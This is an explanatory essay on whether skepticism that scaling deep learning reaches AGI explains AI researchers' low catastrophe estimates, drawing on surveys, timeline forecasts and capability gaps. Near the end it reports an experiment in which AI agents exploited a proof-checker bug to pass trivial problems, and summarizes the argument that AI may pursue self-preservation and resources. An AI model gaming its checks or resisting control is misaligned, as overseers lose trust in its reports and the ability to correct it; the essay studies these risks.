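# Doubt that current deep learning methods reach general intelligence, and how it relates to low estimates of AI catastrophe

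## The doubt, the estimates and the question of timing

Deep learning means training neural networks, programs built from many layers of simple adjustable units, on large amounts of data. This method produced today's leading AI systems, the most familiar of which are large language models (LLMs). Developers train LLMs first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Much of the improvement in leading AI systems has come from scaling, which means using the same kind of method with more computing power, more data and more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

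Many AI researchers doubt that scaling will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Some of the best-known doubters also think an AI catastrophe very unlikely. Their doubt may explain their low estimates, but a person can distrust the present method and still fear what a better one would bring. The doubt could also affect the estimate only through the person's timeline, which is their forecast of when AGI will arrive.

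### What the doubters doubt

Paradigm skepticism is the view that scaling current deep learning methods will not produce general, agentic AI. An agentic system can pursue a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. A paradigm skeptic might expect LLMs to become enormously knowledgeable but never reliable at long independent projects, or to stay brittle outside the material they trained on.

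The opposing camp expects larger models, more data and more computing power to reliably improve performance, according to *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A skeptic can accept this and still doubt that these improvements will ever add up to a general agent. In a 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought it unlikely that scaling current approaches would yield AGI.

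People often mistake three other opinions for paradigm skepticism. One is that AGI is impossible. Paradigm skeptics doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, but most of what they believe about those methods leaves open whether other methods could. A researcher who thinks AGI needs a way of learning that nobody has invented yet may be quite sure that somebody will invent it.

Doubting that current methods will reach general intelligence is also different from believing that AGI is far off. A skeptic who expects the missing idea to be found within five years has a short timeline, while someone who fully trusts scaling may have a long one, because shortages of chips, electricity or data could delay AGI for decades. Most people who hold the doubt probably do expect a long timeline, but how closely the two views are correlated matters a good deal and has to be measured.

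Someone can doubt that current deep learning methods will reach general intelligence and still think today's systems are useful. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, point to AI capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters expected it, and to systems that increasingly work on their own as agents. A skeptic can accept all of this and hold that such successes will not spread to the rest of cognitive work. Useful systems that lack general intelligence could still cause harm, so the doubt alone does not show that current AI is safe.

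The phrase "current methods" is vague. Developers now add long periods of trial-and-error training to LLMs and connect them to tools and outside memory. One researcher may call that more scaling, while another calls it a new idea. The two could then give opposite answers when a survey asks whether current methods will reach general intelligence, even if they agree about every system that will be built in the next ten years.

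### What a catastrophe estimate measures

A catastrophe estimate, often called p(doom), is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction, permanent disempowerment or mass death. These outcomes differ in who survives and what they can do afterward. People might live through permanent disempowerment but have no prospect of regaining control over their future. In a mass death, billions could die and the survivors could rebuild. A person may reasonably put extinction at well under 1% and disempowerment at 10%, so a p(doom) figure is hard to interpret without knowing what question the person was answering.

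The usual historical reference point is an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues say HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher bar than AGI as defined above. The table combines their figures with the shares in the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025).

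| What respondents judged | Answers | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, no date | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, no date | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| HLMI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming it exists | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% | 38% |

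The 5% median and the 16.2% mean in the top row summarize the same 1,321 answers. Half of these researchers said 5% or less, while a minority gave very high numbers that pulled the mean up. Kauk (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. With a spread that wide, comparing the means of doubters and non-doubters can give a different result from comparing their medians.

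The second row is odd because people who read the narrower question, about losing control of AI, gave higher numbers. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be likelier than all of them together. Changing a few words raised the median from 5% to 10%. Chance is a poor explanation because the means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and the reported spread of answers implies a standard error of about 1.2. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to picture.

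Question wording has had far larger effects on other people's estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other rare events. AI researchers' estimates may vary less. Those in the 2023 survey who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

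Asking about catastrophe by a set date makes the estimate depend, almost by definition, on when the respondent expects AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2120 has an obvious reason to answer close to zero when asked about catastrophe by 2100, however dangerous they think AGI would be. Removing the date weakens this dependence, although respondents may still give less weight to risks that seem far off.

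Assumptions built into a question have a similar effect. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who declined to take part, objected that some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI will eventually be built, which not every researcher takes for granted. The objection applies to the bottom row of the table, which is a conditional estimate (a probability that assumes something else happens), but not to the top row. A paradigm skeptic might, for example, answer 1% to the unconditional question, because they expect the technology not to come, and 20% to the conditional one.

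Kestin and Soares asked the top-row question with the added assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before a public talk at Harvard on AI extinction risk, the median answer among 89 attendees fell in the 40–60% range. Kestin and Soares warn against comparing this directly with the researchers' 5%, because the attendees had chosen to come to the talk and picked from seven ranges instead of writing a number.

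Some surveys use mass death as the threshold for catastrophe. In a 2022 poll of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues summarize, 36% agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents judged whether this was plausible and did not estimate its probability. The question also doesn't mention AGI, so someone who firmly doubts that current methods can reach it could still agree because they worry about automated weapons.

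About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports the same 5% median among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who were therefore unlikely to have taken part out of worry, as among everyone else. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suggested to Scientific American that busy senior people would be missing. Grace and colleagues did find that authors with more than 1,000 citations responded less often, at 69% of the overall rate. But 59% of those who did respond put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all participants. The headline median therefore seems a fairly reliable record of what AI authors said in 2023.

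This survey dates from 2023, and AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 figures are still the usual basis for comparison, and both Kauk and Kestin and Soares compared their own 2026 results with them.

The 2023 survey's published results include timelines and catastrophe estimates but no measure of doubt about scaling, so they don't show how paradigm skepticism relates to those estimates. In the closest question, respondents judged that AI progress over the previous decade would have suffered most if computing costs had fallen only half as far, and least if researcher effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. We can't infer doubt about scaling from these answers, because a researcher can believe that cheaper computing drove past progress and still expect little from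 it in the next decade.

### Holding timelines fixed

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things move together. If doubters tend to give lower catastrophe estimates, doubt and estimates are negatively correlated, but the correlation alone is not enough to tell why.

In a hypothetical group of twenty researchers, ten doubt that current deep learning methods will reach AGI. Eight of the doubters expect AGI late and two expect it soon. Of the other ten, two expect it late and eight expect it soon. In this example, doubt does not directly affect anyone's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe. Among doubters and non-doubters alike, half of those who expect AGI late estimate 1% and the other half 7%, while half of those who expect it soon estimate 9% and the other half 15%.

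The doubters then average 5.6% and the others 10.4%. A pollster who asked only about doubt and catastrophe would report a clear link, with a correlation of −0.48. The link disappears when the same people are grouped by when they expect AGI. Those who expect it late average 4% and those who expect it soon average 12%, whether or not they are doubters.

Partial correlation does this sorting arithmetically. It is the correlation left between two beliefs after removing the part that each shares with a third. Write *r* for a correlation, D for doubt, E for the estimate and T for a late timeline:

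partial *r*(D,E) = [*r*(D,E) − *r*(D,T) × *r*(E,T)] ÷ √[(1 − *r*(D,T)²) × (1 − *r*(E,T)²)]

In the example, *r*(D,T) is 0.6 and *r*(E,T) is −0.8. Their product is −0.48, which equals the correlation between doubt and estimate, so the numerator and the partial correlation are both zero. If every doubter had answered one point lower than in the example, doubters and non-doubters would differ by one point within each timeline group, and the partial correlation would be about −0.13.

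In the example, doubt makes people expect AGI later, and expecting it later makes them less worried, so the timeline is a mediator. A partial correlation of zero would then mean that doubt affects people's estimates only through timing. But a zero would not prove this explanation. It would also appear if some people expect all technology to move slowly, and this makes them both doubt scaling and expect AGI later. Causation could even run the other way, if finding catastrophe far-fetched makes people more willing to believe that the technology will stall.

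Removing the influence of timelines also requires a good measure of timelines, and the 2023 answers varied widely with the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, the aggregate answer was 17 years away. When they instead gave fixed years and asked for probabilities, the answers implied 34 years. The combined forecast for HLMI was 2047, while the forecast for the full automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event, was 2116. If a survey measures people's expectations this imprecisely, correcting for timelines will miss some of their influence, which will then look like a direct effect of doubt.

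Comparisons between groups can also mislead. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, against 5% for those educated in North America or Europe, so earlier timelines went with higher estimates across these groups. On the question that took HLMI as given, the medians for those educated in Asia and North America were both 5%. This would fit the explanation that the estimates differ because the groups expect HLMI at different times, but so many people answer 5% that equal medians can hide real differences.

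None of this shows that an individual who expects HLMI sooner gives a higher estimate. Suppose a group has two members. One expects HLMI in 2035 and puts the chance of catastrophe at 8%, and the other expects it in 2045 and gives 12%. In a second group, one member expects HLMI in 2055 and gives 3%, and the other expects it in 2065 and gives 7%. The group with the earlier average date has the higher average estimate, 10% against 5%, but within each group the person who expects HLMI sooner gives the lower estimate. Real groups differ in training, country, profession and social circle, and any of these could affect both averages. Only each person's own answers can show how these beliefs are related within individuals, and no known large survey records doubt about scaling, timeline and catastrophe estimate for the same people.

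What evidence exists bears on whether paradigm skeptics give lower catastrophe estimates than people who think scaling will be enough, and whether any of that difference remains among people who expect AGI to arrive at the same time.

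## How many AI researchers doubt that scaling will be enough

The best-known measure of doubt that current deep learning methods will reach general intelligence is a poll that AAAI (2025) ran for its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. The panel's 24 experienced researchers reviewed 17 topics, including reasoning, robotics and AGI, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. For the poll, AAAI asked its wider community about these topics, and 475 people responded.

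Most respondents (67%) were affiliated mainly with academia, and 19% with corporate research. About 20% were students. North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%. The poll therefore mostly records the views of academics, who tend to have less access than company researchers to the largest models but also a smaller financial stake in them. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) recommend skepticism toward anyone with a financial or political stake in the technology they are assessing.

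Most respondents (76%) thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Similarly, only 27% of the AI experts in a survey by Severin Field thought existing methods could produce it.

"Unlikely" has no fixed numerical meaning. Someone who gives scaling a 30% chance of reaching AGI could reasonably choose it, and so could someone who gives it 10%. The poll counts both as doubters, though they would probably want governments to prepare very differently. It shows that most respondents think scaling probably won't reach AGI, but not what probability they give it.

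The answers also reflect the AI of about two years ago, and respondents might answer differently now. AAAI published the answers in a March 2025 report. According to the report's chapter on factuality, the best models of December 2024 got fewer than half the questions right on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

### How the press changed the question

AAAI asked about current AI approaches in general, but several news outlets reported the result as being about language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* says the 76% were judging the scaling up of LLMs, as does RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* refers to language models in its headline, but to existing AI systems in the article itself.

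The original question covers more than LLMs. Current approaches also include robots that learn by trial and error, systems that learn from video, and specialized scientific programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A researcher could doubt LLMs but still expect trial-and-error learning to succeed, and so not doubt current approaches as a whole. But anyone who thinks that scaling all of these together is unlikely to produce AGI must, to be consistent, think the same of scaling LLMs alone. The share of respondents who doubt LLMs should therefore be at least 76%, and the press versions, if anything, understate the skepticism about LLMs.

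Fortune (2025) kept the original wording but presented the result as apparent support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that just scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI. The poll does support LeCun on that point, but the respondents may not share his ideas about what to build instead.

The question asks only about scaling up, so even mild skeptics can truthfully answer "unlikely". The 76% therefore includes an unknown mixture of researchers who think today's methods need only one modest addition, such as a better form of memory, and researchers who think the field must start again from different principles.

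### Who answered the AGI questions

Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and only about a third of them answered on most of the topics for which AAAI gives a figure. The 76% is therefore probably a share of far fewer than all 475 respondents, although Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* and most other press accounts treat it as a share of all of them.

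For some topics, AAAI states how many people answered. For others, readers can work out the number from the decimals in the percentages. In the ethics and safety section, for instance, 49.38% named responsibility as a pressing challenge and 71.88% wanted more technical research. Those percentages match 79 and 115 people out of 160, and nearly all the other percentages in that section also fit a total of 160. The same arithmetic gives 167 people for the section on AI agents.

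| Topic | Share of the 475 who answered | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | just over 55% | 262 |
| AI perception versus reality | 36% | 171 |
| AI agents | 35% (inferred from decimals) | 167 |
| Ethics and safety | 34% (inferred from decimals) | 160 |
| Embodied AI | 31% | 147 |

This method can't determine how many people answered the AGI question, because the results are reported as whole percentages, which fit too many totals. If the share of respondents who answered questions on the AGI topic was within the range in the table, the 76% is based on answers from between 147 and 262 people. Between 24% and 42% of all 475 respondents would then have expressed the doubt, and most of the others would have skipped the question.

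A smaller denominator makes the figure only a little less precise. The usual margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 160 answers, compared with about 4 with 475. The larger worry is that people who chose to answer the AGI questions may think differently from those who skipped them. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the AAAI chapter on hype chaired by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, includes a reminder to keep this bias in mind when reading its own results.

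The direction of the bias is hard to guess. The true share of doubters is higher than 76% if the AGI questions attracted enthusiasts, and lower if they attracted people tired of hearing about AGI. But doubters are probably still a majority of the 475. Suppose that 160 people answered and about 122 of them were doubters. For doubters to fall below half of the whole group, fewer than 37% of the 315 who skipped the questions would have to share the doubt, compared with 76% of those who answered.

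Extending the result to all AI researchers is riskier, because AAAI's members chose to join an association with roots in older kinds of AI as well as deep learning, and the respondents also chose to take a long survey.

### What the doubters think is missing

The AAAI report explains the doubt by listing things that current systems do badly. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), these include planning far ahead, coping with situations unlike the training data, continuing to learn after training, remembering, reasoning about causes, and dealing with the physical world. Several of these, such as planning and memory, directly affect whether a system can be agentic.

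Respondents disagreed about what else would be needed. One candidate is symbolic AI, in which programs reason from explicit facts and rules instead of patterns learned from data. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% estimated that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques, including 24.8% who estimated at least 75%. The other 38.2% estimated a minimum of 25% or less.

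Respondents who chose the reasoning questions were probably more favorable to symbolic methods than the average researcher, since 79% said reasoning was relevant to their own work. Still, only 23.7% thought reasoning must use a formal system and solver, and only 37.4% thought it must guarantee correct results. So many of them seem willing to call what LLMs do reasoning, while expecting it to fall short of the human level without symbolic methods.

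Others would keep neural networks and change their design. In the section on factuality and trustworthiness, 73% rated research on new neural network architectures as important or very important for making AI factual, and 77% for making it trustworthy. No other approach scored higher. A new architecture could still count as deep learning, so some of the people who doubt current approaches may be expecting a new version of deep learning.

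A third group thinks intelligence requires a body. About 75% of those who answered the questions on embodied AI agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, though most of them had presumably chosen the topic because they already cared about it. The chapter on embodied AI, chaired by Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, argues that an agent learns common sense only by interacting with the real world, not from text and video alone. But it also finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to building embodied agents that match or exceed human performance, and suggests that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks.

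The questions on hype are less informative about scaling than they look. Of those who answered them, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality, and the chapter concludes that they find this perception overblown. But people who think AI gets too little credit would also disagree. Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia, who chaired the report's chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most of the public and most scientists, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems and are a year or two behind the technology.

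### What the poll leaves out about danger

O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of respondents to the AAAI poll put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit first, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. The Decoder reports that, in the same poll, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place and 82% wanted AGI developed by private companies to be under public control.

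The 70% opposition to a pause doesn't show that doubters are unworried, because people can oppose one for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous they think AGI would be. Some may think that no government could enforce a pause, or that it would give the lead to a less careful country. Others may see no need to stop research that they expect to fail. The 82% support for taking AGI out of private hands suggests some concern, since people seldom want this for a harmless product, although they might also want to share the profits.

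The published results contain no sign that the poll asked for an estimate of catastrophe. The chapter on ethics and safety, chaired by Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, discusses the possibility that machines more capable than people will take control, but its summary of the answers gives no such estimate. The pressing concerns it reports from respondents are misinformation (75%), privacy (58.75%) and responsibility (49.38%). News coverage of the AGI answers doesn't mention a catastrophe estimate either. The results therefore show how common the doubt was among those who answered, but not whether the 76% who doubted thought catastrophe less likely than the other 24% did.

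### Researchers who think AGI is inevitable

A much larger survey from University College London (UCL) comes a little closer to linking beliefs about AGI with worry. O'Donovan and colleagues identified 165,226 researchers who had recently published AI papers, emailed a random sample of 99,516 and analyzed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. The response rate was 7.6%. As in the AAAI poll, most respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organizations, but they came from 92 countries, and only 25% were in the United States.

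In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. This is a different question from whether scaling will be enough. Disagreement is also hard to interpret because "inevitable" is a strong word. Someone who expects AGI by 2040 but believes governments could prevent it should disagree. The survey didn't define AGI, so respondents had different things in mind.

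O'Donovan and colleagues then compared the answers with what people wrote when asked what worried them most about AI. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was more likely to name hype, at 10% compared with 2%. These differences are consistent with doubts about AGI making people less afraid of it.

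These answers are weak evidence about catastrophe estimates, however. The question asked for each person's greatest worry, not for a probability. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 5% might well name misinformation because it is already happening. Across the whole sample, only 3.4% gave an answer coded as existential risk, and even among people who think AGI is inevitable, about 19 in 20 named something other than existential risk or alignment. The comparison also does not account for people's timelines.

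The researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and they more often saw its benefits as greater than its risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). Belief in AGI therefore doesn't seem to produce mainly fear. Perhaps people who expect powerful AI give higher estimates of both its benefits and the chance of catastrophe.

### When a panel of forecasters expects AGI

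Neither survey gives a date, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does, though it draws on a different mix of people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, set up the panel to follow the same forecasters for three years, according to its *Introducing LEAP*. It surveys them every month about the future of AI, and some questions concern catastrophe.

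The experts are not all AI researchers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 of them, and more than half come from economics (60) or policy think tanks (97). The rest are 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry. The wave also included 58 superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their record of accurate predictions on near-term questions, and 1,022 members of the public.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked its members about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for this survey as a system that is on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically valuable non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor. In most respects this bar is lower than the one for HLMI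 in the 2023 survey by AI Impacts.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance but expected AGI slightly earlier, in 2047.

The year 2050 is easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI will arrive this century. Consider a forecaster whose answers match all the expert medians. For that person, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%, and the chance by 2039 is 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057 or 2058, if the probability rises steadily between the dates given. (No actual expert need hold this exact combination of views, since each median may come from a different person.)

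LEAP asked members to estimate the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so their forecasts are partly about other people's opinions. A member might expect a system to meet the definition in 2040 but expect the panel to argue about it until 2045. Questions of this sort are easy to misreport. The institute corrected its account of an earlier question after a commenter pointed out an error, and a blogger writing as titotal later published a full explanation of the mistake.

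The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. They add that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions about superintelligence.

We have little basis for judging the accuracy of these long-range forecasts because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, no expert can have a track record of predicting AGI. A shorter-range question in the spring wave hints that experts may underestimate the pace of progress. It concerned a benchmark from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, based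 on how long the tasks take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within 18 days of the survey opening, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of what the median expert expected by December. This is a narrow test, though, and AI has improved unusually fast at software.

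In LEAP's spring wave, the institute also asked experts which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The answers could show how many see the limits of current methods as the main obstacle, rather than, say, a shortage of electricity or new regulation. The institute's published highlights mention the question but not the results.

### Expecting AGI without trusting scaling

A researcher can doubt that scaling will produce AGI, as most AAAI respondents do, and still expect AGI this century, as most LEAP experts do. For example, a researcher might give current approaches a 20% chance of producing AGI before 2100 and, if they fail, a 75% chance that somebody will find a method that works by then. The total chance of AGI this century is then 20% plus 75% of the remaining 80%, or 80%. This researcher would be among the doubters in the AAAI poll and would match the median expert in LEAP.

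An even firmer skeptic, who gives current approaches only a 5% chance, could reach the same total by putting the chance of finding another method by 2100 at about 79%. That figure isn't outlandish, since 2100 is seventy-odd years away and the field is only about seventy years old.

The polls questioned different people, so the number of researchers who both doubt scaling and think AGI is inevitable is unknown. The UCL and AAAI results allow a rough estimate. If 76% of a single group doubted scaling and 51% thought AGI inevitable, at least 27% would hold both views, because the two shares add up to 127%. The overlap would be larger if some of those who trust scaling would not call AGI inevitable. The two samples differ in nationality and in how people came to take part, so the true figure for either one could be lower, but it would be surprising if few researchers held both views.

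Brookings cites the 76% figure in a July 2025 commentary, as part of an argument that AGI seems remote and that existential risk is therefore not an urgent research priority. The poll only partly supports the claim that AGI is remote. It suggests that AGI will probably need something new, but not how long finding it will take, and the median forecasts from LEAP put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about one in five. The commentary also describes building generally intelligent systems as extremely risky until researchers make progress on getting AI to do what its developers intend. Brookings expects the danger later because it doubts current methods, but it bases its view of how dangerous AGI would be on a separate argument about misaligned goals.

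## How the doubt could lower a catastrophe estimate

Sublime (2025), in *The AI Race*, argues that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI, and that any threat from the AI race therefore comes from the limitations, uses and weak regulation of current systems. This conclusion also requires that no other method will produce AGI in the relevant period, or that AGI built by another method would be safe. How plausible that is depends partly on what current systems lack.

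### The missing abilities

Besides the shortcomings the AAAI report lists, such as weak planning and memory, skeptics say LLMs have no goals of their own.

A missing ability could make AI less capable, so that it fails at certain tasks, or less agentic, so that it can answer questions but not complete a project. Or it could only delay AI that is as capable and agentic as people feared, and a delay alone gives no reason to think AGI would be safe.

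The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, interviewed experts in 2025 about what separates current systems from AI that could automate most cognitive labor. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* sorts the obstacles into six groups: work that is hard to check, tasks that take people a long time, messy environments, reliability, adaptability and original insight. AISI mostly chose experts who expect that scaling LLMs will be enough to reach such AI. Their answers still overlap heavily with the AAAI list, so naming these gaps does not make someone a paradigm skeptic. Skeptics and non-skeptics disagree about whether more computing power will close the gaps. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues wrote the full paper on the interviews, *Understanding AI Trajectories*. They attribute much of the progress so far to computing power but are unsure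 how much future progress will need new research.

Parts of the AISI list quickly became outdated. Its summary cites a METR finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Most of AISI's interviewees also saw AI's lack of original scientific insight as a major shortcoming. Since then, AI has constructed a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, one of several such results listed in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). Mathematics is a favorable case because a computer can check a proof. Progress there is weaker evidence about business strategy, where it may take years to learn whether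 a decision was good.

**Continual learning** means learning on the job. The forum series *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment, and an effective one as an agent that learns efficiently from those updates without losing its existing abilities. AI without this ability is less capable at work that people master through years of practice. It is also somewhat less agentic, since a long project usually requires learning along the way.

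But continual learning is a matter of degree, and weak forms already exist, such as the files where coding agents save lessons for later use. The series argues that major advances in AI may not need a breakthrough in continual learning. According to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, Hassabis also counts it among the missing pieces. He expects researchers to supply them soon, so he sees the gap mainly as a short delay.

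Weak **long-term planning** makes AI less agentic almost by definition. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists goal drift, in which a system gradually loses track of its task, as a recurring limit on long-term autonomy. Small errors also compound. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. A system that cannot finish long projects will also struggle to carry out a long harmful one, so this gap reduces danger while it lasts. But a modest gain in reliability could close the gap rather abruptly, as the rise from 37% to 90% shows.

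**Episodic memory** is memory of particular past events. As of 2025, AI systems had made effectively no progress on long-term memory storage, according to the blog post *Continual Learning*, which discusses a proposed set of tests for AGI. An assistant that starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones is less capable in a job that depends on last month's meetings, and would have trouble pursuing any plan for months. Developers can partly compensate by giving a model searchable records. Genewein and colleagues treat such work as an extension of current methods, which suggests a delay more than a lasting limit.

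**Causal reasoning** includes working out what would happen if one acted differently. According to AAAI's chapter on embodied AI, systems that passively take in text or video typically learn which things occur together, while an agent that acts in the world can test its beliefs about causes. The difference shows up when circumstances change. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese article on AI that simulates the world, describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi trips. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to detour.

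LeCun, whom 蒋 quotes, doubts that a system can be a true agent if it cannot foresee the consequences of its actions. On that view, lacking this foresight makes AI both less capable and less agentic, though an AI that misjudges consequences can still cause accidents. Learning to act from records of other people's decisions may also have a deeper problem. If an expert knew something that the record omits, a model that imitates the expert may treat its own guesses as if they rested on the same knowledge. Genewein and colleagues list this among the problems that might require major changes to current methods, but they note that newer models have improved on all of them to some degree.

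It would be hard to tell when someone has filled this gap. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that "world model", the usual name for what is missing, is now used for every shortcoming of current AI. She also says researchers don't know what such a model would have to include.

**Physical interaction** is a missing capability only under some definitions of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, and LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work, so a system without a body could be AGI by either standard. It would be less capable in a factory or a kitchen, but it could still act through computers and could hire or persuade people to do the rest. AAAI says that having a body is sufficient for learning about causes but not strictly necessary. The lack of physical interaction is therefore a weak reason to expect AGI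 to be either late or safe.

A system without **goals of its own** could still have reason to resist people, because people give AI systems goals. The AAAI chapter on ethics and safety sets out the argument that self-preservation and acquiring resources help with almost any objective, so a system could come to pursue them while carrying out an assigned task. The argument assumes a capable planner, and a system too weak to plan might never pursue them.

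Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment that shows a mild version of the problem. Researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organizers. The agents were not assigned to cheat, but cheating let them appear to reach their assigned goal.

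Most of these gaps are reasons to think that AGI isn't here yet, and perhaps that it is far off, but not that it would be weak. AGI must by definition be able to do most cognitive work, and much of that work requires planning, memory, learning and a grasp of causes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties, points out that a system lagging behind people in any one of them cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Any AGI that does arrive will therefore have overcome these weaknesses.

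In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard (2025) measures the distance to AGI by the time it will take to solve problems such as planning, continual learning and reliability, on which he thinks LLMs have made no progress. To argue from these missing abilities that AGI will be safe, a doubter has to point to something AGI could do without, such as persistent goals, or to some feature of the method that will replace the current one.

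### Three routes to a lower estimate

The doubt could lower an estimate most directly by making AGI seem less likely to arrive before the end date in the question. If current methods can't reach general intelligence, someone has to find one that can, and that could take decades.

How much time the doubt adds depends on how AI research proceeds without a breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI research is getting harder in the same way, the missing idea could take a long time to find. But they also point out that AI systems short of AGI may speed up the search. Training 18 times as many people takes years, while the owner of a large data center could start 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks.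 Experiments would still take time, but even a skeptic who is certain that LLMs cannot become AGI should consider whether LLMs could help invent it.

A late arrival might also make AGI less dangerous, by leaving more time for safety work and for institutions to adapt. Governments could develop licensing, compulsory testing and accident reporting. Genewein and colleagues suggest that visible accidents or near misses could change public opinion and the law enough to stop further scaling. Years of experience with weaker systems would produce some of those accidents and near misses.

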